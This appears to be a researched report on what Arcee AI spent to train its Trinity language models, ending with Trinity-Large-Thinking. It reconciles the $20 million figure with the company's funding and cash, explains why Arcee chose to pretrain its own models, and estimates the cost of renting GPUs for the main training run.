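# Arcee AI's spending on Trinity-Large-Thinking: what it costs a startup to train a large open model, and how it hopes to earn the money back

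## Arcee AI, its Trinity models and the terms used

Arcee AI is a San Francisco startup that develops large language models and publishes them for anyone to download. On 1 April 2026 it released Trinity-Large-Thinking, a model with about 400 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) that writes out its reasoning before it answers. The Decoder reported in *Arcee AI spent half its venture capital* that the project cost roughly $20 million, about half of the venture capital Arcee had raised.

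$20 million is very little for a model of that size. Garfinkle (2026), in *Arcee AI trained four models for $20 million*, contrasts that figure with the conventional wisdom that a new model costs billions, although reports in 2025 said one Chinese model, DeepSeek's, cost under $6 million to train. The $20 million was still a lot of money for Arcee, which had never trained anything close to this scale.

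### The company

Mark McQuade, the chief executive, founded Arcee in 2023 with Brian Benedict and Jacob Solawetz. According to AI Engineer's *Local Models*, McQuade and Benedict had worked at Hugging Face, the website where developers publish and download open models. Solawetz came from Roboflow, a computer-vision company.

At first Arcee adapted models that others had released for use by its business customers, rather than training its own from scratch. VentureBeat's *Small Language Models Rising as Arcee AI lands $24M Series A* (2024) reports that in July of that year the company had 25 employees, $2 million in revenue and customers who wanted a small model for one job, such as answering questions about tax or human resources. One of Arcee's techniques was model merging, which fuses the layers of two models of, say, 7 billion parameters each into a single model of 7 billion. McQuade expected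 to employ about 50 people within 18 months, but VentureBeat counted only 30 when Trinity-Large-Thinking came out.

By then Arcee had switched to training its own models from scratch. The Genesis Mission, a US Department of Energy programme for using AI in science, lists the company as a partner that develops open models end to end. Dina (2026) reported in *Arcee AI raises Series B at a $1bn+ valuation* that investors valued Arcee at more than $1 billion in September 2026.

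### What the terms mean

A language model handles text as tokens, which are often whole short words and sometimes parts of longer ones. Arcee built a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens for the Trinity models. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of 1234567, which the software splits into 1, 234 and 567 so that each group of three digits always stands for the same place value, which helps with arithmetic. English web text averages 4.84 bytes, or nearly five characters, per token. A 100,000-word novel therefore comes to about 120,000 tokens, and the 17 trillion tokens used to train Arcee's largest model would fill well over 100 million such novels. Customers who use a model over the internet usually pay per million tokens.

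Parameters, or weights, are the numbers that training adjusts. To predict the next token, the model runs the text so far through a long series of multiplications and additions that use these numbers as coefficients. In practice, a finished model is a set of very large files. At two bytes each, 398 billion parameters take up about 800 gigabytes.

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. Users can then run the model on machines they own or rent, which is called self-hosting, and can train it further without sending any data to the developer. The best-known models from OpenAI and Anthropic are closed. Customers send text to a server through an API (a programming interface) and get text back, but they can't download the model. The developer of an open-weight model may still keep its training data private.

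Arcee first released the Trinity models under Apache 2.0, a common software licence. It moved them on 29 May 2026, according to Plushcap's *Arcee AI Blog*, to OpenMDW-1.1, which the Linux Foundation wrote for model releases. The practical terms stayed the same. Users may modify the models, sell products built on them and distil them, which means training a smaller model on a larger one's outputs, according to Arcee AI's *Trinity is moving to OpenMDW-1.1*.

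Training has two main stages. In the first, pretraining, the model predicts each of trillions of tokens from those before it. After each batch, the training software compares the predictions with the real text and adjusts the parameters slightly to make the correct tokens more likely. The result is a base model, which is good at continuing text but unreliable at following instructions. Given the question "What is the capital of France?", a base model may answer it or may write more quiz questions, because such questions often appear in lists on web pages.

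Post-training turns a base model into something people can use. Developers first train it on examples of good responses. Then they have it attempt tasks and reward the attempts that pass a check, such as whether the answer is in the required format. This stage usually uses far less computing power than pretraining. At any point in either stage, developers can save a copy of the model, called a checkpoint. A single training run can lead to several published checkpoints.

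A reasoning model has learned in post-training to write intermediate steps before its answer. Arcee AI's *Trinity-Large-Thinking*, the model's page on Hugging Face, includes an example in which a user wants a flight from San Francisco to New York. The model first writes that it needs to work out the date of next Tuesday, search for flights and keep those under $300. It then issues a search request with the date and price limit filled in. Writing the extra text takes more time and tokens, but the model tends to do better on tasks with many steps.

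The last term, mixture of experts, explains how a startup could afford a model this large. An ordinary, or "dense", model uses every parameter to process every token. A language model is a stack of layers, and in 54 of Trinity Large's 60 layers Arcee replaced one large block of parameters with 256 smaller sub-networks, called experts, plus one more that is always on. A small component called the router scores the 256 experts for each token and picks four. The layer then adds their outputs together, weighted by score. The next token may go to four different experts. Nobody assigns subjects to the experts, and any division of labour among them emerges during training.

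Developers of such models quote two sizes. The total number of parameters determines how much memory the model needs, and the number of active parameters roughly determines how much computing each token takes. Trinity Large has about 398 billion parameters in total and about 13 billion active, or 3.3%. VentureBeat gave the active share as 1.56%, but that is the share of experts the router picks, 4 out of 256. Each expert holds about 28 million parameters, going by the layer dimensions that Sirovatka and colleagues published, so the five active in each of the 54 layers hold roughly 7.6 billion. The remaining five to six billion active parameters are in parts that every token passes through, chiefly the attention mechanism, which relates each token to the ones before it.

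### The models and who helped build them

Arcee worked up to its largest model through three smaller ones.

| Model | Released | Total parameters | Active parameters | Pretraining tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AFM-4.5B | 29 July 2025 | 4.5 billion | 4.5 billion (dense) | 8 trillion |
| Trinity Nano | 1 December 2025 | 6 billion | 1 billion | 10 trillion |
| Trinity Mini | 1 December 2025 | 26 billion | 3 billion | 10 trillion |
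| Trinity Large | 27 January 2026 | about 398 billion | about 13 billion | 17 trillion |
| Trinity-Large-Thinking | 1 April 2026 | about 398 billion | about 13 billion | same base as Trinity Large |

Lucas Atkins, Arcee's chief technology officer, wrote in *Announcing the Official Launch of AFM-4.5B* (2025) that AFM-4.5B was the company's first model trained from scratch. *The Trinity Manifesto*, Arcee's post launching Nano and Mini, describes AFM-4.5B as a test of whether the company could do this kind of work at all. Arcee then used Nano and Mini to try out the mixture-of-experts design at a size where mistakes cost less. It had meant them purely as practice for Trinity Large, but found them good enough to release, Mini as a compact reasoning model and Nano as an experimental chat model. The December and January dates in the table come from Plushcap, which indexes company blogs.

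Some coverage gives other sizes for Trinity Large. Figures of 398, 399 and 400 billion parameters all refer to the same model, with different rounding. The *Manifesto* lists 420 billion parameters and a 20-trillion-token dataset, but Arcee published it while the model was still in training. The finished model was slightly smaller, and Arcee trained it on 17 of the 20 trillion tokens.

Two other startups did a large part of the work. Prime Intellect, which has raised over $150 million to build open AI infrastructure, managed the clusters of GPUs (the processors used for training) and helped Arcee scale its training software to run on them. DatologyAI selected and prepared all the pretraining data, including more than 8 trillion tokens of synthetic text, most of it web pages that other models had rewritten.

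Arcee has been called a "30-person lab", but people at other companies also worked on Trinity. The technical report has seven authors from Prime Intellect and lists 30 contributors at DatologyAI, as many people as VentureBeat counted at the whole of Arcee. Not all of them will have worked on Trinity full time, and some of Arcee's own staff do other jobs, but 30 is still not a reliable estimate of how many people a similar project needs.

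### Four checkpoints of one model

"Trinity Large" refers to four published checkpoints that share one architecture and one pretraining run. Arcee saved the earliest, TrueBase, after 10 trillion tokens, before the run had included any instruction-and-answer examples and before annealing, the phase near the end of training when developers gradually reduce the size of the adjustments to the parameters. Arcee AI's *Trinity Large*, the January release post, recommends TrueBase to researchers who want to study what a model learns from text alone. Such checkpoints are rare because most published base models were trained on some instruction data.

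Base is the end product of pretraining, after all 17 trillion tokens. It is the checkpoint on which the other two rest.

Preview is Base with a light round of post-training. It can chat, follow instructions and use tools, but it does not write out its reasoning before answering. Sirovatka and colleagues describe Preview as a preliminary release because Arcee had used most of its GPU cluster time for pretraining and had little left for post-training. The Decoder mistakenly applied that description to Thinking, the April model, but the technical report covers Preview and has no results for Thinking.

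Arcee also built Thinking from Base. Atkins (2026) writes in *Trinity-Large-Thinking* that the company spent two months improving and enlarging the post-training process to produce it. Arcee wanted a model for agents, which are programs in which a language model carries out a long task by calling tools such as a search engine or a code editor. Thinking has the same architecture and size as Preview, but the longer post-training gave its parameters different values.

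Arcee published Base on 27 January 2026, so pretraining had finished by then. Thinking followed nine weeks later, in April. Pretraining Base took 33 days on 2,048 of Nvidia's B300 chips, and these are the figures that appear in most accounts of Thinking. Atkins says post-training used 1,152 of Nvidia's older H100 chips. This was presumably the post-training for Thinking, since Arcee had post-trained Preview on the B300 cluster.

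Arcee AI gave the $20 million figure in January, when Trinity-Large-Thinking, released in April, was still in post-training. The figure covered all the costs (computing, salaries, data, storage and operations) of an effort that had by then produced four models. It therefore includes the cost of Trinity-Large-Thinking's smaller predecessors, and may exclude much of the post-training that distinguishes Thinking from Preview.

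## Checking the figure: what was spent, and half of what

The $20 million was about 40% of the venture capital Arcee had raised, so "half" somewhat overstates the share. It was also about two thirds of the cash the company had in the bank when it decided to go ahead, and McQuade cites this larger share when he talks about the risk.

All of these numbers come from Arcee itself, mostly from interviews with McQuade and Atkins. Arcee is private and does not publish accounts, so outsiders can only check whether its statements are consistent with one another and with the known dates and hardware. They mostly are, and journalists introduced most of the errors when they shortened Arcee's statements.

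### What the $20 million paid for

In January, Arcee AI wrote that "this entire effort" had cost $20 million and had taken four models and six months. It did not break the sum down by chips, data and staff, or by model.

Arcee didn't name the four models either, but they are almost certainly AFM-4.5B, Trinity Nano, Trinity Mini and Trinity Large. McQuade said in AAP's December 2025 press release, *Clarifai Selected Inference Provider for Arcee AI's New Trinity Family*, that Arcee had trained three open-weight models in six months. Trinity Large would be the fourth, and in April Atkins listed the same three models as the steps that led to it.

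The six-month period is harder to reconcile with this list. AFM-4.5B came out almost exactly six months before Trinity Large, so Arcee must have done most of the work on it before that period began. The $20 million may therefore leave out some of the cost of AFM-4.5B. That wouldn't change the total much, because AFM-4.5B needed about a sixth as much computing as Trinity Large, judging by active parameters multiplied by training tokens.

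Press accounts attributed the whole $20 million to Trinity Large. In January VentureBeat reported that Arcee had trained the model for about $20 million over 33 days. In April it wrote that Arcee had committed the $20 million in early 2026 to "a single 33-day training run". But the 33 days covered only pretraining. Arcee had noted in January that they did not include post-training or context extension, in which the model learns to handle longer texts. The run must have cost less than $20 million, because the same sum also paid for salaries and the smaller models. The April article also got the date wrong, since VentureBeat had reported in December 2025 that Trinity Large was already in training.

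The smaller models, Nano and Mini, were a significant part of the cost. Atkins told Interconnects, AI researcher Nathan Lambert's publication, that Nano took a little over 30 days on 512 Nvidia H200 chips and Mini took about 45. Together that is about 38,000 GPU-days (one GPU running for one day), compared with about 68,000 for pretraining Trinity Large on B300s. VentureBeat estimates that the B300 is roughly twice as fast as Nvidia's older Hopper generation, which includes the H200. Adjusted for that difference, Nano and Mini together took a little over a quarter as much computing power as Trinity Large.

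Some of this could arguably be counted as a cost of Trinity Large anyway, since a company repeating the project would probably need a practice model like Mini too. The argument is weaker for Nano, which Atkins said Arcee trained because it had spare compute time.

### The missing months of post-training

The Decoder attributed the $20 million to Trinity-Large-Thinking, but Arcee did part of the work on that model after publishing the figure. Atkins told Interconnects in January that Arcee still wanted to do "a whole month of extra RL" (reinforcement learning, the part of post-training that rewards successful attempts). The further post-training took two months. Neither his April post nor an NVIDIA customer story about Arcee, which also treats the post-training of Thinking as a separate stage, gives a cost for it.

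Neither Arcee's posts of January and April nor the press coverage includes this later work in the $20 million. Dina reports that in September Arcee put the cost of its entire 2025 model lineup, including Trinity Large, at about $20 million. This suggests that the figure excludes the work of February and March, which should have raised the total unless the amount was small enough to disappear in rounding. Most likely the company kept quoting its January number.

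The amount could have been substantial. If all 1,152 of the H100s that Arcee used for post-training had run for two full months, they would have logged about 69,000 GPU-days, slightly more than the pretraining of Trinity Large. Because the H100 is also a Hopper chip, those GPU-days would have supplied about half as much computing power as the pretraining. This is closer to an upper limit than an estimate, since Arcee hasn't disclosed how long it had the chips or how busy it kept them.

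The $20 million must include some of the work on Thinking, however. Arcee had a working reasoning checkpoint in January, and Atkins told Interconnects that it scored 75% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The finished model scored 76.3% in April. It is unclear whether Arcee continued from that checkpoint or restarted post-training.

The cost of Thinking alone would be the $20 million minus what Arcee spent on the other models, plus what it spent on post-training after January. These two corrections may roughly cancel, so $20 million could be a fair estimate for Thinking, but Arcee has never published it as one.

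### How much Arcee had raised

Before 2026 Arcee had announced three funding rounds.

| Round | Announced | Amount | Total raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | January 2024 | $5.5 million | $5.5 million |
| Series A | July 2024 | $24 million | $29.5 million |
| Strategic round | July 2025 | not disclosed, probably about $20 million | just under $50 million |

The first two amounts come from VentureBeat's 2024 article on the Series A. *Arcee AI Raises Strategic Round Led by Prosperity7 and M12* (McQuade, 2025) named the investors in the third round but not the amount. Prosperity7 belongs to the venture arm of the oil company Aramco, and M12 is Microsoft's venture fund. The $20 million estimate comes from subtracting the earlier rounds, which total $29.5 million, from the just under $50 million that VentureBeat gave as Arcee's total capital in January 2026. The estimate would be too high if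 Arcee also raised money it never announced.

Two VentureBeat articles get the total wrong. In December 2025 it reported that Arcee had raised $29.5 million to date, which equals the seed round plus the Series A and leaves out the strategic round Arcee had announced four months earlier. In April 2026 it wrote that the Series A had brought the total to just under $50 million, again omitting the strategic round.

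Arcee raised just under $50 million in total, so the $20 million it spent comes to slightly over 40%. The Decoder's "about half" would be accurate if Arcee had spent nearly $25 million or raised only $40 million. VentureBeat's "nearly half" is a little closer but still overstates the share.

### How much it had left

McQuade himself gave a much higher figure in January, when he told Interconnects that Arcee had committed 65% to 70% of its capital to the models. If "capital" meant all the money Arcee had ever raised, that share would be at least $32 million, which doesn't fit with a cost of $20 million.

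His later interview with Garfinkle clears this up. McQuade said that Arcee had $30 million in the bank when it decided to build its own models, and that he proposed spending 65% to 70% of it. That is $19.5 million to $21 million. The actual bill of about $20 million was 67% of the cash, so the plan and the outcome match closely. (Dina reports the 65% to 70% as money that Arcee spent, where Garfinkle quotes it as McQuade's proposal, but here the difference hardly matters.)

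The $30 million was Arcee's bank balance in the middle of 2025, not the $29.5 million it had raised by the end of 2024. Dividing $20 million by the latter, VentureBeat's outdated total, gives 68%, which is close to McQuade's figure only by coincidence. The bank balance very likely included most of the money from the strategic round. Otherwise Arcee would have had to get through its first two years without using up any of its investors' money. In July 2024 its revenue was still small, and McQuade was only hoping to turn a profit in early 2025.

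Arcee raised nearly $50 million and had used up about $20 million of it, net of revenue, by the summer of 2025. It then spent another $20 million on the four models, which left about $10 million. The models cost about 40% of everything Arcee had raised and about 67% of what it had left before paying for them.

The 67% is the better measure of the risk, because Arcee had already spent the earlier $20 million and could not recover it by cancelling the project. It could still choose between keeping $30 million and having four models and about $10 million. At its average spending rate over the previous six months, $10 million would have lasted three more months. Its spending presumably fell once it stopped renting the big cluster, but it still had to pay for the rest of Thinking's post-training and for the servers for Preview, which people were using for free. It did not announce its next funding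 round, the Series B, until September 2026.

According to 凤凰网科技's *美媒揭美国AI最尴尬一幕* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Wall Street Journal report, Arcee bet most of its remaining cash in late 2025. This agrees with McQuade's description, which also measures the bet against the cash Arcee had left. The dates differ because McQuade was talking about the decision, which he and Atkins place in July, while Arcee didn't start the big run until late in the year.

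The 67% figure overstates the extra risk in one respect, because the $20 million includes salaries, and Arcee would have paid many of the same people if it had carried on adapting other companies' models. But the $20 million also leaves out the income Arcee gave up. McQuade told Interconnects that the company had all but abandoned the revenue side of the business while it built the models. Atkins explained that the researchers who trained models for customers also had to train Trinity. Arcee has not published how much revenue it lost. Because the company had little other income, I would expect the lost revenue to matter more than the salaries, since it left Arcee less time to find new money.

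### Reading the claims together

| Claim | Who reported it | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|
| Trinity-Large-Thinking cost about $20 million | The Decoder, April 2026 | Four models cost about $20 million up to January 2026. Thinking's later post-training is probably extra. |
| A single 33-day run cost $20 million | VentureBeat, April 2026 | The 33 days were the pretraining of Trinity Large, which cost less than $20 million. |
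| Arcee had raised $29.5 million | VentureBeat, December 2025 | This was the total before the strategic round of July 2025. |
| Arcee spent about half of its venture capital | The Decoder, April 2026 | It spent about 40% of just under $50 million. |
| Arcee committed 65% to 70% of its capital | Interconnects, January 2026 | It spent about 67% of the $30 million it had in the bank in mid-2025. |

A headline figure for a model's cost is easier to interpret if you know what it counts, what period it covers, and which pot of money it is compared with. For example, in 2024 McQuade told VentureBeat that Arcee could train a model like GPT-3, which OpenAI had released in 2020, for as little as $20,000, a thousandth of the Trinity figure. Arcee was then adapting models that other companies had already pretrained, so the $20,000 presumably covered only the adaptation, not the pretraining.

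## Deciding to train from scratch instead of adapting other models

In July 2025 Arcee had a business adapting other companies' models and one small model of its own, AFM-4.5B. It chose to spend about two thirds of its cash on building up to a far larger model rather than continue with either line of work.

### The business before Trinity

Arcee's original business was post-training. Customers, often large organisations, brought a task and their own data. Arcee started from an open-weight model, usually Meta's Llama or one from the French company Mistral, and later sometimes Alibaba's Qwen. For a specialised field, Arcee first continued the model's pretraining on text from that field and then fine-tuned it, according to AWS, whose chips Arcee used. Emergence Capital's *Arcee AI*, an investor's profile of the company, adds that customers could merge the result with a second open model and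 that they owned the final model.

This work needed little hardware (Atkins told Interconnects that 64 H100s had been enough), but it took a lot of staff time. Customers ran their models on different clouds, and quite a few used CPUs instead of GPUs. Atkins saw a risk that Arcee would turn into a consultancy. McQuade said the revenue from this work had not been "repeatable or sustainable."

Arcee had also taken on a large fixed cost for its size. Perloff reports in *AWS Is Overloaded. These Cloud Startups Are Picking Up the Slack* that Arcee committed in 2024 to spend $8 million with AWS over three years. That is about $2.7 million a year, more than its revenue in mid-2024.

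### Why the founders wanted to change

The old business worked only as long as other companies kept releasing good models for free. By mid-2025 McQuade thought Meta had stopped doing this and Mistral had largely stopped too. Meta's Llama 4 had met a mixed reception in April, and VentureBeat reports that Yann LeCun, a former Meta researcher, later admitted the company had used several specialised versions of it to inflate benchmark scores. Most available models with 3 to 10 billion parameters were at least a year old, according to Arcee AI's *Deep Dive*, a June 2025 post about AFM-4.5B. Atkins said that if Arcee trained its own models and failed, the failure would at least be its own fault.

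This worry was reasonable in 2025 but soon became outdated. Mistral had returned to the Apache 2.0 licence by January 2026, as Atkins acknowledged. *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (Nolan, 2026) names Meta among the most notable recent US developers of open models.

By then the best open models were Chinese, and McQuade said many of Arcee's US customers weren't comfortable with them. Arcee had used Qwen for a while but stopped because customers objected. In *Announcing Arcee Foundation Models*, Arcee wrote that it had met more than 150 businesses in the previous 12 months. It said those that tried small open models had run into licence restrictions and worried about intellectual property. They also had doubts about safety and sovereignty, especially with models from China.

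The founders also had technical reasons. In *The Trinity Manifesto*, Arcee AI wrote that on some demanding tasks, more post-training brought smaller and smaller gains, and the remaining errors seemed to come from abilities missing in the base model. This is plausible, but Arcee published no examples or measurements.

Arcee also expected future applications to keep learning from their users, and argued that building them would require control of both the weights and the training process. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model already controls its weights, so control of the weights is a poor reason to pretrain a model. Arcee did gain knowledge of the training data by pretraining its own model. Atkins said that knowing what data a model was trained on late in pretraining helps him decide what to train it on next. Lambert added that continuing a model's pretraining for a customer requires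 some of the original data to keep the model stable.

Finally, McQuade saw a gap in the market. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had far more money than Arcee, but they mostly sold closed models, and few US companies were giving away large models.

### The options in July 2025

The cheapest option was to keep adapting other companies' models. Arcee would have kept its revenue and most of its cash, and it could have switched to a better starting model whenever one appeared. It would have needed Western models to keep the customers who refused Chinese ones, and by August 2025 US developers offered several.

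| US open-weight model | Developer | Largest version | Main drawback for Arcee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 | Meta | 400 billion parameters, 17 billion active | Mixed reception, and no sign of a successor |
| gpt-oss | OpenAI | about 120 billion, 5 billion active | No base model published |
| Nemotron | Nvidia | 253 billion, dense | The largest version was a modified Llama 3.1 |
| OLMo 2 | Ai2, a non-profit research institute | 32 billion, dense | Much smaller than the leading Chinese models |

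The largest Llama 4, Maverick, was the closest substitute for what Arcee went on to build. It is about the same size as Trinity Large, and Meta had published its base model. Arcee could have started from it and avoided the cost of pretraining, but would still have depended on Meta. OLMo comes with its training data, so Arcee could have used it to answer customers' questions about where a model came from. But Lambert, who was working on OLMo, told Arcee that OLMo's developers were still short of training text. VentureBeat reported that many equally good or better alternatives had slowed adoption of gpt-oss.

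Any of these models would probably have been good enough for a routine job such as sorting invoices, but they were a weaker basis for competing with the best Chinese open models, as Arcee wanted to do.

Arcee could also have continued training its own models but kept them small. This would have fit its website's prediction that the next breakthrough would come from groups of small specialised models, not one "gargantuan" model. Small models cost less to train, and customers can run them on modest hardware. In January 2026, with Trinity Large finished, Atkins still expected Arcee to do best with small models in the long run because they save customers so much money.

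But good small models are plentiful and free. In Arcee AI's own tests, an early version of AFM-4.5B beat the similarly sized Qwen3-4B on five of seven benchmarks. It scored 65% to Qwen's 70% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and 71% to Qwen's 76% on IFEval, a test of following instructions. A customer willing to use Qwen would have had little reason to pay for AFM-4.5B.

A large model could help Arcee make better small ones. Atkins described a case where the large model is very good at processing invoices but the customer doesn't want to host 400 billion parameters. Arcee could distil that skill into Mini or Nano. If the customer also rules out Chinese models, Arcee needs a large non-Chinese model to distil from. A large release would also get the company noticed, and Atkins thought nobody would care about Arcee if it didn't publish open models.

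Arcee's inexperience and the price were reasons not to train from scratch, since one failed run could have used up much of its money. Lambert expected that even a successful Trinity Large would be of little relevance within a year.

Arcee's first public plan, which McQuade announced on 30 July 2025, was to release a model later that year with 120 to 140 billion parameters, 20 to 30 billion of them active. Trinity Large ended up with about three times as many parameters in total but roughly half as many active. It therefore needs about 43% to 65% as much computing per token as the planned model but far more memory, which matters more than computing to the people who run it.

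### Do US customers refuse Chinese models?

Some US companies refuse to use Chinese models, but many others use them. Refusing to send data to a Chinese company's API is very different from refusing to run downloaded Chinese weights on a US server, where the developer never sees the data.

The evidence from 2025 mostly supports Arcee's decision. Menlo Ventures (2025), a venture capital firm, surveyed 150 technical decision-makers between 30 June and 10 July, while Arcee was deciding. DeepSeek had 1% of usage, and Menlo found businesses reluctant to use Chinese companies' APIs. In November the firm surveyed 495 decision-makers at US enterprises. Tully, Redfern and colleagues (2025) used the results in *The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise* to estimate that Chinese open models made up 1% of enterprise API use, or about a tenth of enterprise use of open models.

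These estimates probably understate the use of Chinese models. The November figure approximates money spent, so a cheap model counts for less than an expensive one doing the same work. A share of API use may also miss models that companies run themselves. Menlo also invests in Anthropic, which sells closed models.

There were prominent exceptions even then. Tully and colleagues mention that Airbnb relied heavily on Qwen for user-facing features and that the coding tool Cursor had built its own model on Qwen. Arcee was also an exception. Its 2025 post *Releasing Five Open-Weights Models* describes three models that had been handling customers' work on its platform. Arcee had made one from Llama 3.1 and two from Qwen 2.5.

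There were more exceptions in 2026. Nolan reports that Thomson Reuters adapted Qwen to review documents, which it had previously used Anthropic's Claude to do. Harvey, which makes software for lawyers, built a model on Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Both companies have customers who handle confidential documents, so one might have expected them to be among the last to switch. Spending data from Ramp, a payments company, are weaker evidence of the same trend. Among businesses that buy AI, the share paying for platforms that serve open models rose from 4.5% in January to 6.1% in July, but these platforms offer US models as well as Chinese ones.

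The US government would like to slow this down. Reuters reported in *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026) that officials had discussed making companies such as Airbnb state on their websites that they use Chinese models. Airbnb responded that the great majority of its AI ran on US models and that it used Chinese open models only through approved US providers, according to the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒 (2026). *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), which summarises an Axios report, describes the harsher option of putting Chinese AI labs on the Entity List, so that Americans would need a licence to use their technology. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) reports that the government had not done so by October, though it was restricting Chinese models through procurement bans. A disclosure rule or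 an Entity List designation would give buyers a reason to prefer US models.

McQuade was probably right about the customers he knew. In July 2025 Arcee was selling to healthcare, finance, telecoms and the public sector, where compliance departments have a lot of say. But they are only one part of the market, and nobody has published an estimate of how large that part is. Atkins thought Trinity would suit companies whose lawyers ruled out Chinese models, but he didn't want to make its US origin the main selling point, because he thought people use whichever model is best.

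A bigger obstacle for Arcee was that most businesses weren't using open models. Menlo Ventures put open models at 13% of workloads in July 2025, down from 19% six months earlier, and at 11% of the enterprise market by November. It gave three reasons: open models were nine to 12 months behind closed ones in performance, they were hard to deploy, and businesses avoided Chinese APIs. A US-made model solves only the last problem. Businesses' refusal to use Chinese models was therefore a weaker reason to spend $20 million than the founders suggest, and Arcee's worry about relying on Meta and Mistral was a stronger one.

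### Thirteen researchers for two jobs

Arcee had only 13 researchers for both customer work and Trinity, and contracts and customer calls also took up Atkins's and McQuade's time. As the start date for the big cluster approached, Arcee cut its customer work drastically. Atkins said the company would not have got where it did if it had kept serving ten customers at once.

No budget shows what this cost. If Arcee's revenue had tripled from its 2024 level of $2 million to $6 million a year, six months of revenue would have been $3 million. That is small compared with the cost of the models, but almost a third of the cash Arcee had left in January 2026.

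The company also heard less from customers about what they wanted. Lambert asked whether existing customers were waiting for a better model, or whether Arcee hoped demand would follow. McQuade replied that it was largely "if you build it, they will come."

Keeping even three researchers on customer work would have taken up almost a quarter of Arcee's team of 13. Arcee could also have hired more people. In July 2025 McQuade said it planned to double its research and engineering teams, but by January Atkins wanted to keep them small because he thought a small group made decisions faster.

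### Aiming at a competitor six months away

Arcee released Trinity Large six months after deciding to train it, so the model had to compete with those available in January 2026. If Arcee had aimed to match the best model available in July 2025, it would have been half a year behind at release. But in July it couldn't know what its rivals would publish by January.

Arcee dealt with this by aiming to match a base model, GLM-4.5, which the Chinese company Z.ai had just released. GLM-4.5 has slightly fewer total parameters than Trinity Large but more than twice as many active ones. Atkins said that Z.ai had made GLM-4.6 and GLM-4.7 by further post-training the GLM-4.5 base. A base model therefore stays competitive for longer than any one finished version. If Arcee could match the GLM-4.5 base, it could try to catch up with the newer versions through post-training, which it knew best.

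In January Atkins said that the base model's performance was well within the range he wanted. But he expected that matching DeepSeek, GLM and Qwen in post-training would be Arcee's main challenge for the next six months, and those competitors were still improving. According to Nolan, a Chinese lab had the largest and most capable open model in almost every month of 2026.

### Questions to answer before making the same choice

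- Which customers have turned down which models, and will they pay for yours? Ask whether they object only to Chinese APIs or also to Chinese weights on a US server, and whether they would accept Llama or gpt-oss. One signed contract is better evidence than 150 conversations.
- Is the base model really the problem? Post-train two or three different base models on the same data. If they all fail on the same cases, the fault may lie in the data, and a base model of your own might fail there too.
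- How small a model would do? Set the size by the hardware that customers already have, unless you need a large model to distil from.
- Who will look after customers during training? If the answer is nobody, add the lost revenue to the budget.
- How long will the money last after the release? Assume that the model comes out two months late and that it takes another six months to bring in any revenue.
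- What will you sell if another company gives away a better model? OpenAI released gpt-oss six days after Arcee announced its plan for a model of about the same size.

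## Costing the run: chips, data and staff

Arcee has not broken down its $20 million, but it has disclosed how many GPUs it used and for how long. Based on those figures, the largest item, renting the chips for the main pretraining run, probably cost $6 million to $10 million. Post-training, the smaller models and salaries could account for most of the rest. All dollar figures here for individual budget items are outside estimates.

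### Renting 2,048 GPUs for 33 days

Cloud companies rent out training chips by the GPU-hour, which is one GPU for one hour. The main run used 2,048 B300 GPUs for 33 days, or about 1.62 million GPU-hours (2,048 × 33 × 24).

The hourly price is harder to establish because neither Arcee nor Prime Intellect, which managed the cluster, has published what Arcee paid. The chip was also very new. AWS's *Amazon EC2 P6-B300 instances with NVIDIA Blackwell Ultra GPUs are now available* (2025) announced the first B300 machines on Amazon's cloud, available in a single region, in November 2025.

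Posted prices give a rough guide. DataCrunch's *NVIDIA B300 SXM6*, a cloud company's product page, listed the B300 at $4.95 an hour that November, making it the best match for chip and date. Ionstream (2025), a Houston company, charged $3.50 an hour in August for the slightly older B200, but its one-month contracts are the best match for length of rental. Nebius, another cloud company, has listed the B300 at $6.10 an hour, though possibly not until 2026.

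Two other prices are less realistic for Arcee. Deep Infra advertises the B300 at $2.99 an hour, but only for customers who buy 256 of them and spread the cost over three years. Vantage's *p6-b300.48xlarge*, a page that tracks AWS prices, lists a machine with eight B300s at $142.42 an hour, or $17.80 per chip.

| Offer | Price per GPU-hour | Estimated cost of 1.62 million GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
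| Deep Infra, B300, three-year term | $2.99 | $4.8 million |
| Ionstream, B200, one-month contract | $3.50 | $5.7 million |
| DataCrunch, B300, on demand | $4.95 | $8.0 million |
| Nebius, B300, on demand | $6.10 | $9.9 million |
| AWS, B300, on demand | $17.80 | $28.9 million |

Arcee can't have paid the AWS price, because the run would then have cost more than the whole project. It can't have relied on the cheapest machines either. DataCrunch offered spare B300s at $1.24 an hour, but providers can take back such "spot" machines at short notice, and a run like this needs all its GPUs at once. That leaves a range of about $5.7 million to $9.9 million for the run, with $8 million as a reasonable middle estimate. At the middle price, each day on the cluster cost about $240,000, even when training stalled.

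Even this range is approximate. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), by a research firm that surveys buyers and sellers of computing, explains that companies negotiate most rentals privately, for six months or longer, and don't necessarily pay posted prices. The market favored Arcee in 2025, when providers still had spare GPUs and competed on price. One-year contracts for the older H100 fell to $1.70 an hour that October. But most large providers prefer to rent for at least a year, and Arcee wanted many new chips for little more than a month. Atkins told Interconnects that finding the cluster took quite a while.

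Anyone planning a similar run should get new quotes, because prices have risen. According to SemiAnalysis, the one-year H100 price reached $2.35 per GPU-hour by March 2026, almost 40% above its October low. Nebius' *AI Cloud pricing* later listed the B300 at $9.50, which would make the same 33 days cost $15.4 million. AWS's *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing*, which covers short reservations paid in advance, listed it at $14.04 in August 2026. At that price, the main run alone would cost $22.8 million.

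### The three smaller models

Atkins gave roughly 30 days for Nano and 45 for Mini. If all 512 H200s ran throughout, Nano used about 369,000 GPU-hours and Mini 553,000, or 922,000 together. The true total may be lower. Sirovatka and colleagues write that Nano began on 256 GPUs and Mini on 64 before Arcee moved each to the full 512, and Atkins's figures may include those early days.

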